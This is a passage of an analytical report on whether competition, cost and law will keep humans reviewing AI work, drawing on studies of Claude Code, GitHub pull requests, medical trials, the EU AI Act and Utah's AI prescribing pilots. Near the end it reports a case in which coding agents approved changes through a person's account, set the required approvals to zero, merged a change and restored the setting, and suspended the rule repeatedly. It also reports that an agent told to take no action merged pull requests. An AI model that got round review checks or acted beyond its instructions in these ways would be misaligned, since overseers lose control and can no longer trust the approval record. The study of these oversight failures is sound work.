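A company could save a lot of human effort if its agents asked for help only when they needed it. Recent models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall. But on general-assistant tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had not become noticeably better at telling their own successes from their failures, and some of the newest models had become worse. A person who checks only the work that such an agent flags as uncertain will miss many of its mistakes.

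Coding assistants spread quickly despite being unreliable, partly because a programmer can check the output before using it. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, but nobody would want it to issue refunds unsupervised. Narayanan argues that, for now, an agent can't be general-purpose, automated and trusted with high stakes all at once.

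The study used only two benchmarks, with a single software setup for each. It predates GPT-6, and newer models may be more reliable. The study also did not cover misalignment, and Rabanser and colleagues stress that a consistent, robust and well-calibrated agent can still pursue goals its user never intended. Better reliability could therefore remove a company's main business reason for checking an agent without making the agent better aligned.

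An average reliability figure also doesn't show how severe the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic, and recommends examining everything an agent did during a task as well as the final result. A company that sees an agent's error rate fall from 5% to 1% might reasonably stop checking its routine work, even if one of the remaining errors would delete the customer database.

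### Who plans and who executes

The best evidence on who frames AI work outside the AI companies comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to Claude or the user. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run.

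On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions after each instruction. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users controlled execution, and about 16 when Claude controlled planning.

People do most of the framing in the Claude Code sessions studied, but Claude already does about 30% of it. Its share across all use may well be higher, because the study left out non-interactive sessions, in which nobody is there to answer the agent's questions. Anthropic says these make up a substantial part of activity.

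Users who knew more about the subject succeeded more often. Sessions with apparent novices reached verified success (backed by hard evidence such as passing tests) 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users whom the model rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, against 5–7% for everyone else. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a script should enforce could count as an expert without knowing how to program. In sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations succeeded 29% of the time, nearly as often as the 34% for people in software.

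These comparisons suggest that people help by understanding the problem, even when they can't write the solution. However, Anthropic judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type, value and subject, which reduces some biases but probably not this one. It also couldn't see whether anybody used the code afterwards.

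Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, and much less came from moving from intermediate to expert. If this holds more widely, agents need people who understand the problem reasonably well, and they are much easier to find than leading specialists.

### Whether adding a person improves the result

People may take part in a process without improving it. To find out whether they help, researchers have to compare how well the person and the AI do as a team with how well each does alone.

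*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but modestly worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combinations tended to fall short of that mark when making decisions, and did better when creating something. They beat it when the person alone was better than the AI, but fell below it when the AI was better. The experiments predate today's agents, and many used much simpler systems, but the last result suggests that adding a person may worsen performance more often as AI improves.

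A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose an AI gives the right answer with probability *a*. A reviewer wrongly overturns a share *w* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. Together they are right with probability

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose a reviewer overturns 10% of an AI's right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. She raises accuracy to 66% if the AI alone is right 60% of the time, but lowers it to 84% if the AI is right 90% of the time. She stops helping once the AI passes 75%, even though her skill hasn't changed. To remain useful after that, she would have to overturn fewer right answers or correct more wrong ones.

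Medical trials with GPT-4, by now an old model, gave mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with GPT-4 or with only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

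In a later trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions about how to manage patients. This time GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 points. But the physicians who used it did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the trial provided no clear evidence that they added anything to its answers.

Microsoft compared a newer system, MAI-DxO, with a group of generalist physicians in a study published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and described in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

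The study compared the AI alone with physicians who weren't using it, so it can't show whether the two would do better together. They might, if the physicians knew which answers to doubt, but overturning even a modest share of the AI's correct answers could cancel the benefit. Suppose the AI is right in 83 of 100 very hard cases. A physician who overturned one in five of those right answers would lose about 17 correct diagnoses, and would have to correct all 17 of the AI's mistakes to break even.

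People are thought to still have an advantage in research judgment, but the evidence in this area is thinner. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the AI's choice better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. These figures show Claude improving at decisions that researchers sometimes get wrong, but not that it has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor.

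In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, though the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, which reduced people's role to choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules, but without that framing the agents would have had nothing to optimise.

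All these comparisons measure average success. A reviewer who lowers that average may still be worth having to reduce catastrophic risk. If most of her mistaken refusals cause short delays and one of her corrections prevents the loss of a city's water supply, the correction outweighs the delays. But a company that measures only how many tasks get done will see the delays every week and may never see the disaster she prevented.

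### When the law or morality requires a person

The law can hold someone responsible for an AI's work, however good that work is. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Liability gives companies a reason to check what their AI tells people, but it doesn't oblige them to have a person read each answer, and an airline could decide that occasional compensation costs less than reviewers.

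Other laws, such as European rules on high-risk AI, do require a person to take part. These laws stay in force as AI improves, but they look more burdensome, because each required review delays work that might have been fine without it. Narayanan says in the AI as Normal Technology keynote that regulation often forbids productive uses of AI, in many cases for good reasons, and that it will have to change before those uses can spread. Legislators could keep the requirement for human involvement, loosen it, or leave it in place while the review becomes a formality.

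There can be a moral case for leaving decisions to people even if AI would make better ones. Narayanan imagines a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people. He calls this dystopian whether or not the systems are aligned, because it would harm human dignity and democratic government. He makes a similar argument about science, where he thinks human understanding is part of the purpose, so a solution without it isn't enough. OpenAI, which is trying to automate AI research, also accepts in its September report that whether to proceed should depend on informed democratic choices.

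This argument is much stronger for decisions that depend on what a person wants than for questions of fact. If software diagnoses pneumonia correctly more often than doctors do, insisting on a doctor's judgment could lead to deaths. But whether a patient should accept a painful treatment for a few more months of life depends on what the patient wants. AI might explain that choice well, and might even predict what the patient would choose, but that wouldn't give it the right to decide.

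Better AI therefore directly reduces the technical need for people and creates pressure to relax the legal one, but leaves much of the moral need intact. But when a company removes people it still needs for technical reasons, the work usually fails, which gives the company a reason to put them back. If it ignores a moral need, its product may still work well, so customers, employees or governments have to object before anything changes.

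## Does competition remove human reviewers?

A company can decide not to pay for human reviewers even if they would make its work better or safer. If enough organisations do this, premise 2 fails.

Competition could push companies to cut back on human review, because reviewers must be paid and waiting for them takes time. A company that skips review can charge less or move faster than a rival that keeps it. It also bears only part of the harm that reviewers would have prevented, because some of that harm falls on other people. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, extend this reasoning to governments and armed forces. They warn that all of these organisations might have to cut back on expensive human checking "or risk being outcompeted", so that AI systems end up in critical roles without having to plot to get them. They present this as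 a possibility and don't estimate how likely it is.

Whether competition removes human reviewers depends a lot on what review costs compared with the damage it prevents. Review may cost little by comparison, and courts may make a company pay for the harm it does to others.

### What review is worth to the company that pays for it

Suppose a software company ships 1,000 AI-written changes a month and pays $50 to have each one reviewed. Two of the changes are harmful. Each harmful change that goes live costs the company $100,000 in repairs and lost customers, and costs other people $1 million. In this invented example, the company bears only one eleventh of the total cost of a harmful change, so its interest in review can differ from everyone else's.

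| Catch rate | Harmful changes stopped per month, on average | Monthly cost of review | Saved by the company | Saved by the company and others together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.3 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $330,000 |
| 25% | 0.5 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $550,000 |
| 50% | 1 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $1,100,000 |

If reviewers catch 15% of harmful changes, the company loses $20,000 a month by employing them, although society as a whole gains $280,000. At 50%, the company comes out $50,000 ahead and would keep them without any outside pressure. Review pays for the company when

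catch rate > cost of one review ÷ (share of changes that are harmful × company's loss from each)

which here is 50 ÷ (0.002 × 100,000) = 25%. Counting everybody's losses, it pays at any catch rate above about 2.3%. Between those two figures, society wants the reviewers and the company doesn't.

Companies therefore have a reason to remove poor review. A manager might try to keep it by telling reviewers to spend half as long on each change, which cuts the cost to $25. Review would then pay for itself if reviewers still caught 15%, since the threshold is now 12.5%. But if haste lowers the catch rate to 10%, the company still loses money on review and catches less than before.

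Better AI can also weaken the case for review by making harmful changes rarer. If the rate falls from two in 1,000 changes to one, reviewers have to catch 50% of the harmful changes to justify their cost.

The company in this example would have a reason to drop review even if it had no rivals. Competition matters most when its managers would rather keep the reviewers and accept the loss. A less scrupulous rival can use the $20,000 to lower its prices, and customers who can't tell whether software was reviewed will tend to buy the cheaper product.

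Fairly small differences could reverse the company's decision. If it could pick out the 200 riskiest changes, and both harmful ones were among them, review would cost $10,000 and still save it $30,000. A court could also make the company pay for some of the harm to others. At a catch rate of 15%, the company would break even on review if it had to pay about 7% of other people's losses.

### A model of verification costs

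The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a similar conflict into a model of the whole economy. In their model, a company hands a task to AI when that costs less than a human wage. It pays for verification only when that costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on checking the task. The cost of verification is

cost to verify = *w* × *t* ÷ *S*

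where *w* is the wage, *t* is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, and *S* is the stock of human experience. Checking an image takes seconds, so *t* is tiny. A corporate strategy may take years to fail, so *t* is very large, and an agent can produce impressive quarterly figures in the meantime.

Catalini and his co-authors use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The zone tends to grow because more computing power lets AI do more tasks without making people any faster at checking them. Companies still have a reason to deploy AI on these tasks, because they keep the gains and bear only a fraction of the harm.

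That fraction determines how much companies spend on verification. In the software example, it is $100,000 out of $1.1 million, or about 9%. If it falls to zero, the model predicts that companies will spend nothing on verification. Companies also have a reason to wait for others to act, because one company's verification produces tools and precedents that competitors can use for free.

The model also explains how a shortage of reviewers could get worse over time. People gain experience by doing routine work or by practising in simulations, and they lose it at some rate *d*. Experience eventually settles at

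*S* = (time spent on routine work + time spent on simulated practice) ÷ *d*

If AI takes over half the routine work and nobody does simulated practice, experience eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They cite research that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline fits their account but doesn't show that reviewers have become worse. Experienced reviewers may also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data.

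The paper concludes that keeping a human in the loop is "dynamically unstable", but this conclusion comes from the model's assumptions rather than from measurements. The wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power are inputs that the economists don't estimate for any real industry. The model also allows for remedies. Liability raises the budget, simulated practice rebuilds experience, and better monitoring reveals mistakes sooner. The argument is most convincing for work whose faults appear late, and much less so for a mathematical proof that a person or a machine can check easily.

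### From one company to a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition could cause people to lose much more than their jobs as reviewers. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems can't function without human participation. About 60% of US GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and workers spend their wages on things that people want. If AI did the work instead, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, strikes would lose their force, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

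They attribute much of the pressure to the market. They expect AI to make faster and eventually better decisions about investments and supply chains, so a company that insisted on strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage. Companies can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to follow labour laws and pay taxes on wages, but they face few equivalent costs for AI. Once people expect AI to take over a field, they have less reason to train for it, so fewer people can supervise the AI later.

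Kulveit and his co-authors expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which could keep governments from stepping in. They also argue that it isn't enough for each AI system to do what its designers intend, since the designers themselves are under pressure to compete. People might even grow richer while losing their say in what the economy is for, which would make the loss easy to overlook.

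John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raises a similar concern in his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He expects strong economic incentives to let AI run companies, and perhaps armies and governments, even if developers align their most powerful systems. AI-run companies could operate much faster than human-run ones, and AI doesn't need pay or motivation as employees do.

Schulman proposes a "leash" that the AI would apply to itself. Before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing an employee, the AI would have to ask a person for approval. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks before approving it, so the AI might first have to teach them the background and even quiz them.

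This ought to improve the catch rate, but it would also cost more. Suppose each such review cost the software company $200 and caught 60% of harmful changes. Reviewing all 1,000 changes would cost $200,000 and save $120,000. Reviewing only the 100 most consequential changes would cost $20,000 and save the same $120,000, provided that both harmful changes were among them. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how people define a consequential action. It also relies on the AI to ask when it should and to teach honestly, so it offers little protection against a misaligned AI.

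Schulman calls his own idea "deeply flawed" and expects strong pressure to abandon it because it would slow things down. He worries even more that regulators could require human approval where it does no good. His example is the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied to keep them. The example counts against the claim that competition always removes people, though a public transport system faces less competition than most companies.

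Another objection is that delegating decisions to AI need not mean losing power. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* presents the argument that people will leave most decisions to AI once it is much better at making them, and will then lose control of the future. It also gives the counterargument that people already own software far superior to them at many tasks without seeming to lose power to it. A delivery company whose software plans every route still decides where to deliver. Kulveit and his co-authors reply, in effect, that earlier technologies automated narrow tasks and left people to decide how to use them, while AI may take over those decisions as well. The disagreement is therefore largely about what counts as losing power. If people keep choosing the goals and can replace the software, they needn't lose much control by giving up the smaller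 decisions.

### Claude Code's new default

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, its widely used coding agent, from human approval to an automated check. Claude Code now sends each action to a classifier, a program that tries to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the change applied from August 14 to new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless users had chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps.

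Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests. That would be a large advantage over a rival who still stopped to approve each command. But people who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure their usefulness or safety.

Anthropic also presents the change as an improvement in safety. In an experiment it commissioned, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of permission requests and had begun to bypass the checks altogether. Without an automated check, then, many users may have ended up with no check at all.

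This roughly fits the cost example. If human reviewers catch little and a cheap program catches more, a company has a reason to replace them even if it cares about safety. Anthropic made the program even cheaper for Claude Code users on these plans by no longer charging them for the extra computation. Competition may also have played a part, since OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, has an automated review mode too. But Anthropic didn't mention competition as a reason in its announcement, so we can't tell from this case how much it mattered.

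People still review some of what agents do. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, leaves research agents running overnight and has engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Users have lost a human check on individual actions. Anthropic built both the agent and the AI that checks it, so the two may have the same blind spots, a danger that Catalini and his co-authors also warn about. A person who barely reads the requests is a weak safeguard too, but their mistakes have different causes from an AI's.

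### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing how far doctors' role in prescribing can be reduced. In October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they reach a pharmacy, and for about the next 500 only after the AI has issued them. Oversight then becomes less rigorous. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, gives slightly different numbers for the middle stage and reports that doctors will eventually review only a sample of cases.

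So the doctor is in the loop for the first 100 patients and on the loop after that. For a while, a doctor still reviews every prescription, but a bad one may reach the patient before the review. Later, most prescriptions will not be reviewed by a doctor.

A trial of 100 patients is small. If doctors found no serious mistakes among them, they could be 95% confident only that the rate of such mistakes was below about 3%. Another 500 cases without a serious mistake would lower that limit to about 0.5%. Nolla also says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which is reassuring if they resembled the patients it now treats. This approach seems sensible for acne creams, but the same number of patients would be far too few for a drug whose rare side effects can be fatal.

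The main pressure here seems to be the cost and scarcity of doctors rather than a faster rival. A subscription costs $4.99, which leaves little to pay a doctor to review every case. State officials point to a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. Some patients might otherwise get no treatment, so the harm from removing a reviewer has to be weighed against the harm from making everyone wait for one.

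Utah has relaxed the licensing rules for Nolla without reducing the company's responsibility for harm. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. In terms of the cost example, Utah lets Nolla spend less on review while trying to keep mistakes expensive for the company.

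An earlier pilot in Utah shows that a company may plan to remove human reviewers while they still disagree with some of its AI's decisions. Since January 2026, a chatbot called Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions there. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, doctors disagreed with 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended. The sample was small, Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and a disagreement doesn't prove that the renewal would have harmed the patient.

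*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, July 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every prescription renewal, but that the company expected to automate the process fully soon. In March, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had called for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. The program's own oversight board consists of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor.

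### Liability, reputation and slow work

Lee, whose defence of human control appeared earlier, thinks that Bengio and Hinton overestimate what organisations gain by cutting review. He points out in Understanding AI that many banks and hospitals could already be much more productive if they were less cautious. They stay cautious because the people who sign off on a bad decision can face serious financial, professional and legal consequences, while nobody gets fired for being too cautious. He expects AI agents to push some organisations to take more risks, but not to make them abandon human review.

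Lee also expects different companies to make different choices. A video game start-up might skip code review, while a large hospital system might spend months testing an update. He thinks AI could lead to more review, because programmers who no longer write routine code will have more time to check it. This is plausible as long as companies keep those programmers and the amount of code doesn't grow faster than the time they have to review it.

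Some theoretical work also suggests that expensive review can lead companies to use less AI. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that agents lower the cost of assembling work from many sources more than the cost of defending the result. A company that has to answer for the work therefore gains less from assembling it with agents when verification is expensive. This is compatible with the theory of Catalini and his co-authors, who predict careless deployment when companies escape the consequences. Whether companies use less AI or deploy it carelessly depends largely on who bears the losses when something goes wrong.

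Lee's other argument is that review adds little delay to slow physical work. This is a strong argument for factories and clinical trials but a weak one for software, online advertising or financial trading. If an agent writes a software change in ten minutes and then waits four hours for a reviewer, the work takes 25 times as long. Even for a factory, the argument applies better to reviewing the overall design than to reviewing the thousands of small choices made along the way.

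Liability works best when the harm is big enough to matter to the company but not so big that the company can't pay. Suppose a company is worth $50 million, and one in a million of its AI's changes would cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10,000 per change, so if reviewers catch 15% of the damaging changes, each review prevents an average of $1,500 of damage. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so each review saves it an average of only $7.50. If a review costs $50, a company that cares only about money will skip it.

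Compulsory insurance can help with this, because an insurer may be able to pay more than the company and may demand proper checks. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete on how much risk they can cover once they have to pay for failures. But no insurer could compensate people for an AI takeover, and there might be no court left to order compensation. Rules or conscience would have to motivate companies to review for that danger, because they wouldn't expect to pay for it afterwards.

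### Laws that require a person

A rule that applies to all competitors removes the advantage of skipping review. The EU's AI Act attempts to set such a rule. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and border control, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override the system's output and stop the system.

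For most systems, however, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A human on the loop can be enough, so an employer might comply by having one trained person monitor a system that screens thousands of job applications. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. At least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

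Article 14 was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The delay was partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

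Supporters also publicly justified the changes as a way to reduce burdens and protect Europe's competitiveness, as Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the human oversight duties for the listed uses remain unchanged. Europe has therefore delayed its requirement for human oversight by 16 months without repealing it, though that is a long time at the current pace of AI.

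A legal duty also can't guarantee that review will be any good. In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that the Act calls for a person who can override an AI system, but that the systems penalise that person. McClune complains that the model determines how much correction from a user counts as normal, and that the user can then only start over. McClune also cites a report by 404 Media that some contractors, hired by OpenAI to provide human judgment of its models' answers, lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

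Airliners are a better example of people staying in place for decades. They once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots, but manufacturers automated much of the engineer's work, and from the 1980s regulators allowed new large jets to fly without one. Commercial pressure therefore removed a person, but only after regulators had accepted that two pilots were enough.

The industry has since explored having one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025, a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two. The concerns included a pilot falling ill or asleep without anyone noticing, and the loss of one pilot's checks on the other. Airlines could save money with smaller crews, but the regulator expects proof of safety before it will allow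 them.

Bengio and his co-authors want a similar burden of proof for the most powerful AI systems. They would require developers to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits, and would hold them liable if the case's claims turned out to be false. But an AI system's faults may stay hidden for years, and several companies may share the blame. A plane crash, by contrast, is public, investigators can usually find its cause, and the airline loses its aircraft and its reputation.

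### Where reviewers are likely to stay

Reviewers are most likely to keep their role in jobs like designing a power station or running a drug trial, because the work is slow anyway, mistakes are expensive for the organisation that makes them, and a regulator has to agree before anyone removes the reviewer. Lee is probably right that competition won't drive people out of such decisions soon. They may do less of the detailed checking, but someone will still have to understand the proposal well enough to take responsibility for it.

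Competition is much more likely to remove the people who approve individual actions by software agents. There are too many requests, waiting for each approval takes long compared with the work itself, and an automated check may catch more problems. Claude Code's new default suggests that human review of plans and finished work will outlast these approvals. Companies may also stop having people review finished work if its faults are rare, appear late and mostly harm people outside the company, as is the case for much routine business software.

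Competition is unusually dangerous in AI development and the military, two fields that matter especially for catastrophic risk. AI development is done on computers, where work moves fast, and several companies have models of similar strength, so a delay can cost a company its lead. Armed forces may fear that an enemy will act while they wait for a human decision, and unlike companies, they don't lose customers when they make a mistake. Bengio and his co-authors observed that early governance measures often left out both military AI and systems still in development, so the rules that might keep human reviewers were weakest in these fields.

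It is therefore reasonable to expect Premise 2 to hold in much of the economy, but not to rely on it to prevent catastrophe. Rules could make it more reliable if they bound all the main rivals. National law can bind companies in one country, but competing armies, or AI companies in different countries, would need an international agreement and a way to check that the others were complying.

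## How much AI work a person actually reviews

Premise 3 requires people to review the work that matters, but organisations that keep human reviewers may have them read only part of what AI produces. The best evidence on this comes from software, because GitHub, the main website for sharing code, publicly records proposed changes and the comments on them.

### Pull requests with no recorded review

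*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for fairly popular public projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had comments only from AI reviewers. A person took some recorded part in 5,350 of the pull requests, or about 16%.

People could take part in a review while contributing very little. About 28% of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, and 7% dealt with other automated tools. The researchers grouped the rest together because they couldn't reliably separate detailed criticism of the code from remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

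Duma and colleagues class every pull request without comments as unreviewed, but they warn that this doesn't show that nobody looked. A maintainer may read every line, find nothing wrong and merge the change without writing a word. The study's figures also include pull requests that were never merged, and an unread proposal that nobody accepts does no harm. The 61% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the agents' code went live unread.

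People's own work often goes without recorded review too. For projects that had both kinds of pull request, the researchers compared the two:

| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Any recorded part by a person | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed by people alone, as a share of those reviewed | 8% | 25% |
| Human comments that only instruct an agent | 26% | 2% |

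In these projects, agents' work was slightly more likely to be reviewed than people's work, and people took part in reviews of each about equally often. But people seldom reviewed agents' work without AI reviewers also taking part, and more of their comments on it were instructions. The study didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, which could explain some of these differences.

Human participation also varied a lot by project. In projects where the data contained only agents' pull requests, a person had a recorded part in about 10% of those pull requests, a third of the rate in the shared projects. Some of these projects may have had nobody available to review except the person running the agent.

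How often pull requests skip a recorded review also varies by agent. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) examined 29,585 completed pull requests from the same collection, about 70% of them from OpenAI's coding agent. Of that agent's pull requests, 76.5% were merged or closed straight after initial development, with no recorded review stage, compared with 38% for Claude Code and 35% for Cursor, another coding agent. OpenAI's agent usually works through the account of the person running it, who may have read the code before opening the pull request, much as programmers check their own work.

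Chung and Hassan also found that almost all merges came from people's accounts. For the three agents that usually started the work themselves, automated accounts merged fewer than 0.1% of pull requests. A human was therefore nominally in the loop nearly every time, even when there was no sign that anyone had reviewed the code.

### More reviews, perhaps with less attention

Most of these pull requests date from April to September 2025, and review habits have changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked a different set of public projects and found that the share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the level for human work, about 14%, by early 2026.

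This supports premise 3, though it depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human work was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

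When the goal is to catch a misaligned agent, it seems right to count the developer as a reviewer, since the developer is a person who can reject the agent's work. But a developer who wants the task finished may review that work less critically than a colleague would.

More people may be reviewing agents' code while each pays less attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests during the first seven months of 2025. Between the earliest tenth of their reviews and the latest tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written work in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

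Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had probably become used to approving agents' work and were inspecting it less closely. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would have kept commenting as much as before. This isn't convincing, because a reviewer who reads just as carefully but finds fewer faults will also approve more and comment less. All the main agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of whether the code had improved. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes the time a pull request spent waiting, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

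### Approvals that a person may not have given

A recorded approval doesn't always come from a person. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes what happened at Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit-analysis software. The company wanted evidence for an upcoming security audit that a second person had approved every change to its product. It set GitHub to block any change to the main code until an account other than the author's had approved it and the tests had passed.

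Between October 3 and October 16, 2026, 263 changes went into the main code, excluding routine updates by a bot. All of them satisfied the rule, but 71 (27%) relied entirely on an approval that a coding agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs that an agent had written it. GitHub still showed these as one person checking another's work.

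GitHub records which account approved a change, which version it approved and when, but not whether the account's owner made the decision. Manji, the technical lead, ran many agents at once, all signed in to the same account. Sometimes Manji made a decision and had an agent pass it on. At other times Manji left the decision to an agent whose job was to look for faults. GitHub recorded both kinds of approval in the same way.

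The agents' saved transcripts don't show whose decision each approval was either. They show only that an agent sent it, and Manji kept no separate list. Anywhere from none to all 71 of the changes could therefore have gone in without a human decision.

One of the company's two engineers approved each of the other 192 changes, but may not have read them in full. One engineer told Manji that AI reviewers read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided. The engineer still exercises judgment, but a person who mainly checks an AI's findings may miss what the AI overlooked.

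The conditions a person attaches to an approval can also get lost. Shortly after the study period, the same engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody fixed a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

The agents could also switch off the rule meant to control them, because the lead's account had permission to change it. On September 29, before the company began enforcing the rule without exceptions, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, agents repeatedly suspended the rule under an emergency procedure. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests.

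All this comes from one company with a three-person engineering team, as described by its technical lead. Manji chose which incidents to record and manages the two engineers who answered the survey. The strict rule had been in force for only two weeks. The case can't show how common such approvals are, but the same problem can arise wherever agents use people's accounts.

Agents' use of people's accounts could also affect the larger studies, which infer from the account whether a person or a machine acted. Duma and colleagues removed the disguised bots they could identify, but an agent that occasionally uses a real person's account is much harder to spot. Some of the 16% of pull requests with recorded human involvement may therefore have had none.

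Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from a list of named people. This would help, as long as agents can't use those people's accounts or change the list. The company hadn't yet made these changes when Manji wrote the paper.

### What a 97% approval rate means

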